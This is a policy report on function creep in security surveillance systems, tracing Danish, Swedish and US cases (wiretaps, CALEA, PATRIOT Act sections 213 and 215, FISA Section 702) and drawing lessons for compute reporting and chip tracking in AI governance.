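# Function creep in security monitoring systems, and what it implies for monitoring AI computing

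## What counts as function creep?

Function creep is the expansion of a monitoring system beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. For example, a parliament approves telephone tapping against terrorists, and some years later the police use a later version of the same power against thieves. Scholars have applied the term to police databases, medical records and phone location data. It now matters for artificial intelligence because several plans for preventing dangerous AI depend on monitoring, and a narrow system built by a state for that purpose may not stay narrow. AI monitoring is too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from older systems.

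This report considers two kinds of AI monitoring, compute reporting and chip tracking. Compute reporting is a duty to tell an authority about large AI training runs or large computing clusters. The duty usually starts at a compute threshold, an amount of computation counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). This amount serves as a proxy for danger because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, governments often learn what an AI system can do only after its developer has trained it. Under that paper's scheme, companies would notify the government before a training run at the leading edge, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Only a few companies could do such runs, once or twice a year. Chip tracking means verifying where advanced AI chips are, by inspection,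 company attestation or signals from the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments follow the resale of high-end chips and make large computing providers report where their data centres are. Both kinds of monitoring also pick up activity other than dangerous AI. For example, electricity use can reveal a large training run, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

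### Koops's definition

Koops (2021), a law scholar at Tilburg University, remarked that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase "function creep" but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. *The concept of function creep* defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

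The "proper activity" is the job the system ought to do, which may be much less than it can do. A "transformative" change makes it a different kind of system. "Imperceptibly" means that people don't notice the change as it happens, because each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does.

Denmark's police DNA database is a good example, traced in detail in *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017). Parliament intended the database, which opened in 2000, for homicide, sexual assault, arson and a few other serious crimes. Burglary had not come up in six years of debate, and the law barred the police from registering burglars. But the law restricted only the registration of identified people, and the police could store unidentified traces from any crime scene. Police on the island of Bornholm, which had a burglary problem, used this provision together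 with a new laboratory technique that could read DNA from the saliva on a cigarette end. They collected cigarette ends and bottles at burglary scenes, had the profiles stored, and compared them with blood samples from people they later charged. One early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all other profiles in the database. Parliament allowed the registration of burglars in 2005, several years after the police had begun using the database to investigate burglaries.

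Function creep is "therewith contestable" because the change happens without debate. Innovation also changes what a system does, but nobody calls it creep. The difference, according to Koops's earlier draft of the paper, is that with creep the people responsible do not acknowledge the change as transformative, so the discussion it needs does not take place. To call something function creep is to demand that discussion, but it does not settle how the discussion should end. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* gives the example of driving licences, which began as a traffic-safety measure and became general identity cards. Few people would want to undo that change.

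In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Arif Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. He argues that designers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, so creep is how they normally work. He adds that someone has to decide what the "correct" purpose was, and that this is usually whoever holds power. He also argues that a use can do harm even if it never happens. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the government, although Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data.

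The point about design seems right, and it is a reason to ask what a monitoring system could do as well as what its founders say it will do. But the claim that creep is how *any* such system works is too broad, because repurposing takes effort and sometimes stalls. European governments planned to link their national DNA databases by August 2011, but Bøge and Lauritsen found the network still only partly working some five years later, held up by missing political majorities, mismatched DNA profiles and home-made software. Also, if every system creeps by definition, it makes no sense to ask how often creep happens.

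### Five dimensions of expansion

A system can grow in more than one direction. Naarttijärvi (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, separates three in a study of Swedish surveillance law: the depth of the picture that surveillance gives of a person, the scope of people and matters open to it, and the safeguards against abuse. Scope covers several things that can move independently, so it helps to split it. That gives five dimensions:

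- New purposes: the authorities use the system for an aim outside the original one, as the Danish police did with burglary.
- New users: another agency or country gets access. Police forces across the EU can now order searches in the Danish database.
- Wider coverage: more people or activities fall under the system. The Danish database held about 400 people's profiles in January 2001 and more than 110,000 by 2017.
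- Deeper collection: the system gathers more about each person. This can happen with no change in the law. Swedish legislators went on reusing, almost word for word, an old assessment that communications metadata (the record of who contacted whom, when and from where) was not very sensitive, while the data itself grew from numbers dialled on a landline into minute-by-minute location.
- Weaker safeguards: the protections loosen. Naarttijärvi's term for this is safeguard rollback, and he keeps it apart from creep because the stated purpose stays the same. It belongs on the list all the same, since people accept a surveillance power together with its limits and might have refused it without them.

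Proposals for AI monitoring already contain pressure to expand in two of these ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that the reporting threshold for data centres will probably have to be lower than the one in a 2023 US executive order, which would widen coverage. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that states which do not trust chip monitoring may demand full visibility into what the chips are running, which would deepen collection. In both cases the pressure comes from the monitoring's original purpose, so it can arise without an outside agency that wants to use the system for something else.

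### Sweden, 1973 to 2026

Sweden's preventive surveillance, which aims to stop future crimes rather than investigate past ones, began with a 1973 act. With a court order, the authorities could tap the phones of foreigners whom the state wanted to deport as members of a terrorist organisation but could not send home because they would be in danger there. The act usually covered between zero and three people a year. Legislators conceded that it departed from normal legal safeguards and accepted it only because it affected so few people.

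The limit held for some time. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and to foreigners without deportation orders. It refused in 1988: "To make further exceptions is out of the question." A second inquiry rejected wider preventive powers in 1989, although its members saw no sign that terrorism was declining.

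In 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, parliament gave the Security Service preventive surveillance powers against terrorism and certain other national-security crimes. The target did not have to be a deportable foreigner. The change greatly widened coverage and added new purposes, but the government pointed to the 1973 rules as proof that it was not unprecedented. Naarttijärvi calls this cherry-picking, which is hard to dispute given what the 1988 committee had written about those same rules. He found that after the first step, each reform was defended as unexceptional by pointing to an earlier one.

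The 2012 act changed most of the dimensions at once. It gave law enforcement agencies access to stored metadata, including a phone's past locations, for their intelligence work. The agencies approved their own requests, without a court. They had to show that the information would be of "particular importance" against crimes that could bring two years or more in prison, but they did not have to show any set level of suspicion.

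In 2015 legislators loosened a safeguard without changing the power's purpose. Under the 2007 act, the Security Service had needed "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a specific kind of serious crime. An evaluation found this test hard to meet. Evidence of a future crime is scarce, and where it exists it tends to trigger an ordinary criminal investigation. Legislators blamed the test for the power's poor results and replaced it with one that required a "significant risk". The threshold was lower still for people connected to a suspect organisation, for whom a fear that they would support its crimes was enough.

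Signals intelligence, the interception of communications by the defence radio agency FRA, followed a similar course. When FRA gained access to cables crossing the border in 2008, there was a fierce public backlash, and the government clearly separated military intelligence from policing. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection. In 2013 they gained the right to direct it (new users), on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 a rule against using the material in criminal investigations replaced that condition, because the condition would have forced FRA to stop reporting on a terrorist plot as soon as the police opened a case.

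Some changes limited the agencies' powers. Also in 2019, after a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, Sweden transferred the approval of metadata requests from the agencies to prosecutors.

The expansion continued in March 2024, when the Swedish Government's bill *Preventiva tvångsmedel för att förebygga och förhindra allvarliga brott* proposed to extend the 2012 act to serious fraud, benefit fraud, theft and smuggling, and to add room bugging and house searches to the 2007 act. The bill also included the lower test for members of an organisation, introduced in 2015, as a ground for bugging a room. A court of appeal objected that protecting money should not justify as much intrusion as protecting people. The government replied that serious economic crime also finances other organised crime. It rejected some requests, including one from the tax agency to use the 2012 act itself. Since October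 2025 both acts have also covered offences by children under 15, according to the Swedish Government's *Key acts and ordinances entering into force in late 2025/early 2026*. Brussels Signal's *Swedish government proposes to wiretap minors to tackle gang crime* (2025) reported that the proposal behind that change would let police and customs officers monitor minors without concrete suspicion of wrongdoing. Parliament last changed the 2007 act's clause on criminal groups this spring, in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2007:979)* (2026).

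### What does not count

Heavier use of a system for the same purpose is not function creep. If the police tap twice as many terrorist suspects because there are twice as many, under the same rules, the system is still serving the purpose people accepted. An officer who looks up a former partner in a police database is breaking the rules, but this isn't function creep either, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Bornholm police, by contrast, kept to the letter of the law. Predictions of function creep don't count either, though they are common in the literature. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on the COVID-19 pandemic, found that the discussion of creep in that writing was largely speculative.

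Sources disagree on whether it is function creep when a new law, passed after open debate, replaces a system's original purpose. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses the term to mean expansion "without an explicit decision", and *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* ties it to reuse without clear legal authority or safeguards. Under either definition, a change approved by a vote in parliament would not seem to count. Yet *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* applies the term to American prescription databases that state laws explicitly opened to the police.

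Koops's definition suggests asking whether legislators presented the change as the break that it was. FRA's cable access in 2008 was a new power, and Swedes fought over it as one, so it isn't function creep. The 2007 act also went through parliament, but the government defended it as a continuation of the 1973 rules, so it counts. This test takes judgement, and some cases will stay arguable, but exempting every change with a statute behind it would exclude most of what happened in Sweden.

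### Purpose limitation and sunset clauses

One of the two standard legislative safeguards against function creep is purpose limitation, the rule that data gathered for one stated purpose may not be used for another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a softer version, which forbids further processing that is "incompatible" with the original purpose. Kornweitz notes that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the principle on national-security grounds. The general rule is therefore weakest in security monitoring, where it matters most, so protection there has to come from specific provisions such as Sweden's ban on using FRA material in criminal investigations.

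A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The longer list of crimes in the 2024 Swedish bill expires at the end of September 2028. According to the Swedish Government, secret surveillance laws fairly often start with a time limit and an evaluation. A 2020 law that lets the authorities covertly read data on people's devices had a five-year limit, and after a little over two years ministers appointed an investigator to advise on making it permanent. A sunset clause guarantees that the question of whether to keep a law comes up again, but the answer depends on who evaluates the law and what they measure. Sweden's Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws, asked for clarity on who would evaluate the 2024 changes and how.

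## Did American wiretap and post-2001 powers stay with the crimes that justified them?

The United States publishes yearly figures on its wiretaps and some of its secret searches, so anyone can compare the stated purposes of these powers with their actual use. Lawmakers justified wiretaps in 1968 mainly as a tool against organised crime, and a new law on secret searches in 2001 mainly as a tool against terrorism. Investigators use both mostly in drug cases. However, both laws allowed this from the start, so they are weaker examples of function creep than critics often suggest. The National Security Agency used a third power only against terrorism, but collected the phone records of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

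### Wiretaps since 1968

Federal wiretap law dates from Title III of a 1968 crime act, which lets a judge order a wiretap only for listed offences. *Wiretapping and Crime Control Ideology* describes how Attorney General Robert Kennedy built support for a new law by letting the mobster Joseph Valachi testify about organised crime. Fighting organised crime became the law's stated purpose, but the list went well beyond it and included espionage, treason, murder, kidnapping, robbery, counterfeiting and dealing in narcotics or marijuana.

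Congress has kept adding to the list. Some of the main additions are:

- 1970: racketeering and illegal gambling businesses
- 1984: sexual exploitation of children, and failure to report currency transactions
- 1986: any federal felony, if the tap is on electronic communications such as e-mail
- 1996: theft of trade secrets, migrant smuggling and passport fraud
- 2001: terrorism offences, chemical weapons and computer fraud
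- 2006: price-fixing and other antitrust crimes
- 2012: theft of medical products
- 2015: forced labour

Congress made all these changes by open vote, but it put some of them in laws about other subjects. It added the antitrust crimes, for instance, in the act that renewed the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law. Congress also loosened one safeguard. In 1968 only the Attorney General or a specially designated Assistant Attorney General could approve a federal application. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* now also allows designated deputies in two divisions of the Justice Department to do so.

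The longer list extended wiretap powers to new purposes, by small steps that few people noticed, but it seems to have had little effect on what investigators tap phones for. In the early 1970s most orders concerned gambling, and drugs later took its place. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 wiretaps by federal and state authorities. Drugs were the most serious offence in 51% of applications, conspiracy in 7%, and homicide or assault in about 6%. The drug share was 79% in 2015, but the drop probably overstates the change, because adding the applications that cited drugs together with other offences brings the 2025 figure to 83%.

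The number of wiretaps has also fallen, by 58% since 2015. Some of the last year's fall comes from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog in 2024 and went from 1,157 wiretaps to 416. The totals leave out reports that failed the office's data checks, which may explain a little of the decline. Even so, a power can gain new legal purposes while being used less. Wiretaps are expensive (an average of $92,963 each in 2025), so investigators have a reason to keep them for large cases.

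### CALEA and the duty to build in a tap

By the early 1990s, digital switches and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder to carry out. The FBI asked for help, and in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA. It requires phone companies to build networks that authorities can tap, a capability called lawful intercept.

CALEA requires a telecommunications company to be able to pick out one customer's calls as they happen, along with the numbers that the customer calls or receives calls from. The company must deliver both to the authorities outside its premises, without exposing other customers' calls. The law didn't give the police any new right to listen, so they still need a court order or other legal authority, and a company employee has to take part in switching on a tap.

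The Act exempted private networks and "information services", which, according to the House committee's report on the bill, included e-mail providers, online services such as America Online, and internet service providers. Phone companies did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key. The authorities could not demand a particular design of equipment.

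The exemption for internet providers lasted about a decade. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to apply CALEA to broadband. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that can exchange calls with the ordinary phone network, and gave them until May 2007 to comply. It relied on a clause that let it cover any service replacing "a substantial portion" of local telephone service. The FCC reasoned that broadband had replaced part of local telephone service because people used to dial up to the internet over a phone line.

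Universities, libraries, technology companies and civil liberties groups challenged the order. They argued, among other things, that the FCC had just classified broadband as an information service under a different law, which freed it from other telephone regulation. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order in 2006 by two votes to one. The majority held that the two laws defined their terms differently, and that a service could be only partly exempt from CALEA. Judge Harry Edwards dissented on broadband because he thought the exemption plainly covered it.

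This looks to me like a fair example of function creep through wider coverage, though an arguable one.

Congress had understood internet providers to be outside the Act, and the FCC presented including them as keeping up with technology. But Congress had also written the replacement clause in anticipation of something one day replacing the telephone.

The limit on decryption has lasted better. The FBI spent much of the 2010s asking for a law that would cover encrypted messaging services, but didn't get one. This hinders investigators considerably. In the 2025 figures, officials met encryption in 525 wiretaps and failed to decipher the messages in 486 of them.

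### When outsiders use the tap

A network that the police can tap is also a target for anyone else who wants to listen. In January 2005 a switch at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, began producing error messages about undelivered texts. Vodafone called in Ericsson, the switch's maker. The cause was rogue software, which was eventually found in four switches, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007). The software had been tapping the phones of the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other prominent people, including an employee of the US embassy.

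The intruders used a wiretapping system that Ericsson had already built into its switches for the police, which copied calls to a second line. Vodafone had the tapping functions but had not bought the management software that would normally control them and keep a record of each tap. The rogue software turned the functions on directly and sent the copied calls to a set of prepaid mobile phones. IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry* concluded that "anything the good guys can do, the bad guys can do, too", and the security researcher Schneier (2007) was similarly unsurprised in *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal*.

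The American case is larger, but the part that intercept systems played in it is less clear. In September 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into US carriers. The FCC (2025) counts at least eight. Press reports in October said the hackers had reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed part of this, saying that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use that last kind of information to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. But the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the intercept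 systems, and hackers can steal call records without using those systems.

The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception, and it proposed new cybersecurity rules. Three industry associations asked it to reconsider, and in November 2025, under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposal. The FCC now considered the ruling legally wrong, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration* (2025). In a draft of the order, it also called the earlier approach vague and ineffective, and pointed to security measures that carriers had agreed to take. Gomez (2025) objected in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the attack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses.

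The law therefore still requires carriers to make their networks tappable and to control taps on their own premises, but CALEA no longer imposes the broader duty to secure the network that the January ruling found in it. Whether this rolled back a safeguard depends on whether one thinks the Act ever contained that duty.

Neither break-in is function creep, because nobody with authority over the Greek phone network decided that it should serve a new purpose, and the hackers didn't change what CALEA is for. But function creep and break-ins are both risks because the equipment can do more than the law permits. A purpose limitation can restrain an agency that obeys the law, but it won't stop hackers.

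### Secret searches under the PATRIOT Act

When police search a house, they normally have to leave a copy of the warrant. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act lets a federal court delay this notice, so that officers can search in secret and tell the occupant weeks or months later. A judge must still find probable cause, as for any search warrant, and also find reason to believe that immediate notice could cause harm, such as leading a suspect to flee or destroy evidence.

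The table shows how many delayed-notice warrants federal courts have granted. The figures up to 2012 come from *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014), which estimates those before 2007 from partial counts. The later figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report*, in the editions for 2019 through 2023.

| Fiscal year | Warrants granted | Share for drug cases |
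| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 23 | – |
| 2003 | 24 | – |
| 2004 | 61 | – |
| 2005 | 94 | – |
| 2006 | 174 | 75% |
| 2007 | 419 | 72% |
| 2008 | 760 | 62% |
| 2009 | 1,145 | 74% |
| 2010 | 2,379 | 74% |
| 2011 | 3,733 | 72% |
| 2012 | 5,601 | 77% |
| 2019 | about 18,000 | 72% |
| 2020 | 19,462 | 71% |
| 2021 | 19,614 | 70% |
| 2022 | 18,174 | 71% |
| 2023 | 16,914 | 72% |

Terrorism accounted for few of the warrants, with 6 in 2007, 21 in 2010 and 34 in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) lists fewer than 250 terrorism investigations among close to 20,000 warrants for 2020, or a little over 1% at most.

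The growth is less alarming than it looks, because the count covers every kind of warrant with delayed notice, while Congress wanted to know how often agents secretly enter homes and businesses. Witmer-Rich notes that the count includes phone tracking, GPS devices and e-mail searches. Investigators used to do much of this with court orders that were easier to get than a warrant and were not counted. As judges began to insist on warrants, the same tracking started to appear in the figures. The Supreme Court added to this shift in 2018 by requiring a warrant for a phone's location history. Some of the increase therefore reflects a stronger safeguard, and the figures can't show whether secret entry into homes has become more common.

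The digital rights group EFF compared 47 searches in the first year and a half with 11,129 requests in 2013, which made the rise look even steeper. The 2013 figure appears to include requests to extend earlier delays. EFF also noted that only 51 of the 2013 requests concerned terrorism, and that point still holds. Counting different kinds of warrant together can inflate the total, but it can't explain why drug cases outnumber terrorism cases so heavily year after year.

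Judges rarely refuse these requests, denying 73 of 16,987 in 2023. They also granted 9,324 extensions, usually of 90 days. But Senator Patrick Leahy had told the Senate in 2001 that he expected courts to allow no more than seven days in an ordinary case.

### Was Section 213 ever about terrorism?

The government's defence is that Section 213 was never limited to terrorism, and its text does cover evidence of any federal crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004) argued that it "merely codified" a power courts had recognised for decades, and openly promoted its use against drugs. The paper describes two terrorism investigations and five drug investigations. In one drug case, agents followed a car full of ecstasy from the Canadian border, drove it away with a duplicate key while the driver was in a restaurant, and scattered broken glass to make the car look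 stolen. The traffickers did not realise they were under investigation, and police later arrested more than 130 people.

The record of 2001 partly supports this defence. Attorney General John Ashcroft promoted the bill as a way to stop terrorist organisations "before they strike again", but critics pointed out its wider reach before the vote. Representative Jerrold Nadler, whose district included the World Trade Center, asked about secret searches in all criminal cases, "What does that have to do with terrorism?" Representative Bobby Scott complained that the bill was general search and wiretap law, and said that a version confined to terrorism could have passed weeks earlier. Senator Orrin Hatch replied that such warrants were already in use all over the country, and did not claim that the new ones would be only for terrorists.

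In 2000, a year before the attacks, Congress considered delayed-notice searches as part of legislation against methamphetamine, but dropped them after objections. Supporters had wanted the power for drug cases before the attacks gave them the votes to pass it, so it did not start in counterterrorism and drift into drug cases.

The claim that Section 213 changed nothing is harder to defend. Before 2001, two federal appeals courts had set different tests for secret searches. The one in California held that the Constitution restricted them and required a strong showing of necessity for delaying notice beyond seven days. The one in New York required only a good reason. Congress adopted a nationwide test closer to the looser one, while Hatch and the Justice Department described the change as tidying up. Koops's definition depends on whether those responsible presented the change as the break it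 was. By that test, the creep in Section 213 is the weaker safeguard rather than the use against drug dealers, which the bill's text openly allowed.

### Section 215 and the phone records

Section 215 of the same Act did have a limited purpose, so it cannot be defended in the same way as Section 213. Since 1998 the FBI had been able to demand records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, about people it had specific reasons to think were foreign agents. Section 215 let it demand "any tangible things" from anyone, without linking them to a particular suspect, but only for an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying.

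The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to approve the collection under Section 215. By then the law required records to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The court accepted the government's argument that terrorists' calls were somewhere among everyone else's, that analysts could find them only by searching the whole collection, and that the whole collection was therefore relevant.

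Phone companies then sent the NSA daily records of who had called whom, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. To search them, an analyst had to start from a number reasonably suspected of links to a terrorist group. The analyst could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone has 75 contacts, the third step alone reaches about 420,000 phones (75 × 75 × 75).

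The purpose was still counterterrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, describes the database as part of the NSA's counterterrorism mission. But coverage expanded from records with some connection to an investigation to records of ordinary people's calls. The data also went to a new user, the NSA, although Section 215 had given the power to the FBI.

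The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the PATRIOT Act in the House, protested that Congress had never meant to allow it. The Act's text is better evidence than his memory, since he was speaking twelve years after the vote, when the programme had become unpopular. The text's requirement of relevance makes little sense if every phone call in the country can meet it.

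A majority of the oversight board came to a similar view in the board's January 2014 report, which its chairman presented to Congress the following month (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The majority said that the records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the law did not let the NSA collect them. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* quotes the board's finding that it could not identify "a single instance" in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. This is strong evidence because the board had seen classified material. The board recommended ending the programme.

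The programme ended in stages. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. Section 215 expired at the end of that month, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the power but banned its use in bulk. From late November 2015 the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those within two steps of a specific number.

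Under the narrower system, the NSA still received more than 534 million call records in 2017 from orders covering 40 targets, though this counts every call and includes many duplicates. In 2018 the agency found that companies had been sending it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under the system. It stopped using the system early in 2019. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The FBI's power to obtain business records then returned to roughly what it had been before the PATRIOT Act, except in investigations that had already begun.

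## How did foreign-intelligence data come to be searched for Americans?

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 to succeed surveillance that President George W. Bush had secretly ordered after the September 2001 attacks. The agencies may not use it to target Americans anywhere, but they do collect messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets. For years the FBI searched the collected messages for information about Americans on a large scale, often breaking its own rules. Those searches have fallen by 94% since 2022, but Congress and the agencies have meanwhile widened Section 702 in other ways.

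### From a foreign target to an American's e-mail

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that had approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215. Each certification names a category of intelligence, such as counterterrorism or foreign governments, and comes with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The court approves the categories and the rules for up to a year, but not the individual targets.

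Analysts choose the targets and must record why they believe that each one is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have, send or receive intelligence in a certified category. The target doesn't have to be a suspected terrorist or spy. The NSA or the FBI then orders an American provider to hand over the messages of a particular e-mail address or phone number.

If the target writes to someone in Ohio, the agencies get that message too, but not the rest of the Ohioan's inbox. Officials call this incidental collection. An analyst can later search the collected messages for the Ohioan's name or address. This search, called a U.S. person query, needs no warrant, but the analyst must have a specific factual reason to expect it to turn up foreign intelligence.

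The NSA's first rules under Section 702 barred it from searching the contents of messages for Americans. In October 2011 the court let the agency drop the ban, noting that the FBI's rules already allowed such searches. Congress renewed the law in December 2012 without changes, and most of the public learned of the new rule only in August 2013, from the Snowden leaks. This seems to be the clearest case of function creep in the history of Section 702. Lawmakers had defended the power as aimed at foreigners, and officials secretly adjusted the procedures so that it could be used to look up Americans as well.

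### Searches by default

The searches became routine at the FBI partly because of a software setting. Agents often used one system to search several collections at once, and it included Section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI chose this default so that agents wouldn't miss anything relevant. Many agents searched the data without meaning to, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published the report when the board had too few members to vote on it.

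The FBI's rules also let agents search purely for evidence of ordinary crime. In 2018 Congress required a court order before agents could read the results of some of these searches. As of September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a few cases that required one.

In May 2023 the government published a 2022 surveillance court opinion describing roughly 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had looked up people suspected of storming the Capitol in January 2021, people arrested during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and crime victims. One analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress, saying that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found a sufficient foreign link for only eight of the search terms. A later opinion described searches for a US senator, a state senator,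 and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

The improper searches were rule-breaking rather than function creep. But the crime searches and the default setting were FBI policy, and they made a foreign-intelligence collection part of ordinary domestic police work.

### How far did the searches fall?

The FBI counted 3,394,053 U.S. person queries in the year to November 2021. This number is a poor baseline, though critics have often cited it. Almost all of the 3.2 million queries in the first half of that year came from a few bulk searches by a single user, who was looking for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat to American infrastructure. The figure also includes repeated searches for the same term, which the FBI excluded from 2022 onwards, so later figures are not directly comparable.

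The figures from 2022 onwards are a better guide. The figures below come from PCLOB and from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)'s *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The FBI counts each year from December to November.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. person search terms, FBI | 119,383 | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| U.S. person search terms, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 4,684 | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
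| Foreign targets | – | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Sensitive queries, FBI | – | – | 227 | 839 |

These are still rough measures of how many Americans the agencies look up. One person may account for ten search terms, and a "U.S. person" can be a company. When the FBI runs a batch of searches together, it counts all of them as U.S. person queries if any one of them is. For the second row, the NSA counts the terms its lawyers approved, including some that nobody used.

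Much of the drop in these searches came before Congress acted. In the summer of 2021, the FBI started making agents opt in to searching Section 702 data and required a lawyer's approval for batch searches of 100 or more terms. In 2023, it required that approval for every batch search and made agents write down their reasons before searching rather than after.

### The 2024 reform law

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years. The Act wrote most of the FBI's changes into law and added some new ones. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every U.S. person query in advance, and the Justice Department must audit each query within 180 days. The Act also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, unless they are meant to prevent death or serious injury or are needed to meet legal duties such as disclosing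 evidence to a defendant.

The early results are good. The Justice Department found that 98.5% of the FBI's U.S. person queries from April to November 2024 followed the rules, as did 98.66% over the full year to April 2025. At the 2025 volume, an error rate of 1.34% would mean about 100 improper search terms a year. In October 2025, the department's inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to engage in the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. ODNI reports that Section 702 data led the FBI to open no criminal investigations of Americans outside national security from 2023 to 2025.

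A comparison with earlier compliance rates would be unreliable, because auditors used to check only samples from some field offices, and one analyst can greatly change the rate. From December 2023 to May 2024, the error rate for all FBI queries was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

It is also unclear how much of the fall came from agents making fewer improper searches. Justice Department officials suggested that the paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline also discouraged agents from making legitimate ones. Witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI might miss a threat as a result. There is also anecdotal evidence that some agents read through the data by hand instead of searching it, which would lower the number of searches without protecting anyone's privacy.

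### The filter that nobody counted

The audits cover only searches that the FBI identifies as U.S. person queries. For a decade starting in 2014, the FBI's main system for FISA data had a "participants filter" whose uses were not counted as such queries. After running a search, an agent could use the filter to pick one person from a list of those in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The filter required no reason or approval, and it kept no record of each use.

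Justice Department reviewers noticed the problem in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that each use of the filter was a new query, told the court, and had the FBI switch it off. The FBI later switched it back on in a form that records each use and applies the normal rules.

People disagree about how much this matters. PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed a subset of what the agent had already retrieved. The Justice Department judged that most of these searches, "but not necessarily all", would have met the standard if the original search did. The department found no sign that agents had used the filter for improper searches of Americans.

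The staff's argument is reasonable about which messages agents could see, but weaker about how they could search them. A search for a foreign suspect might return thousands of messages, and the filter let an agent go straight to those of one American without the written reason or approval that the rules require for a search for an American. Nobody can now work out how often this happened, so the true number of searches before 2025 is higher than the published one by an unknown amount. The 98.66% compliance rate also leaves out most of a year of filter use.

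### What grew in the meantime

The 2024 Act that restricted the FBI's searches also widened Section 702 by adding the international drug trade to the kinds of foreign intelligence that the agencies may collect. In February 2025 the surveillance court refused the government's first application for a drug certification. It objected that the NSA's and CIA's rules would let through information about Americans' drug crimes that was useful for prosecuting them but not, as the law requires, necessary for countering international trafficking. The agencies amended the rules, the court approved them in April, and collection began in mid-2025.

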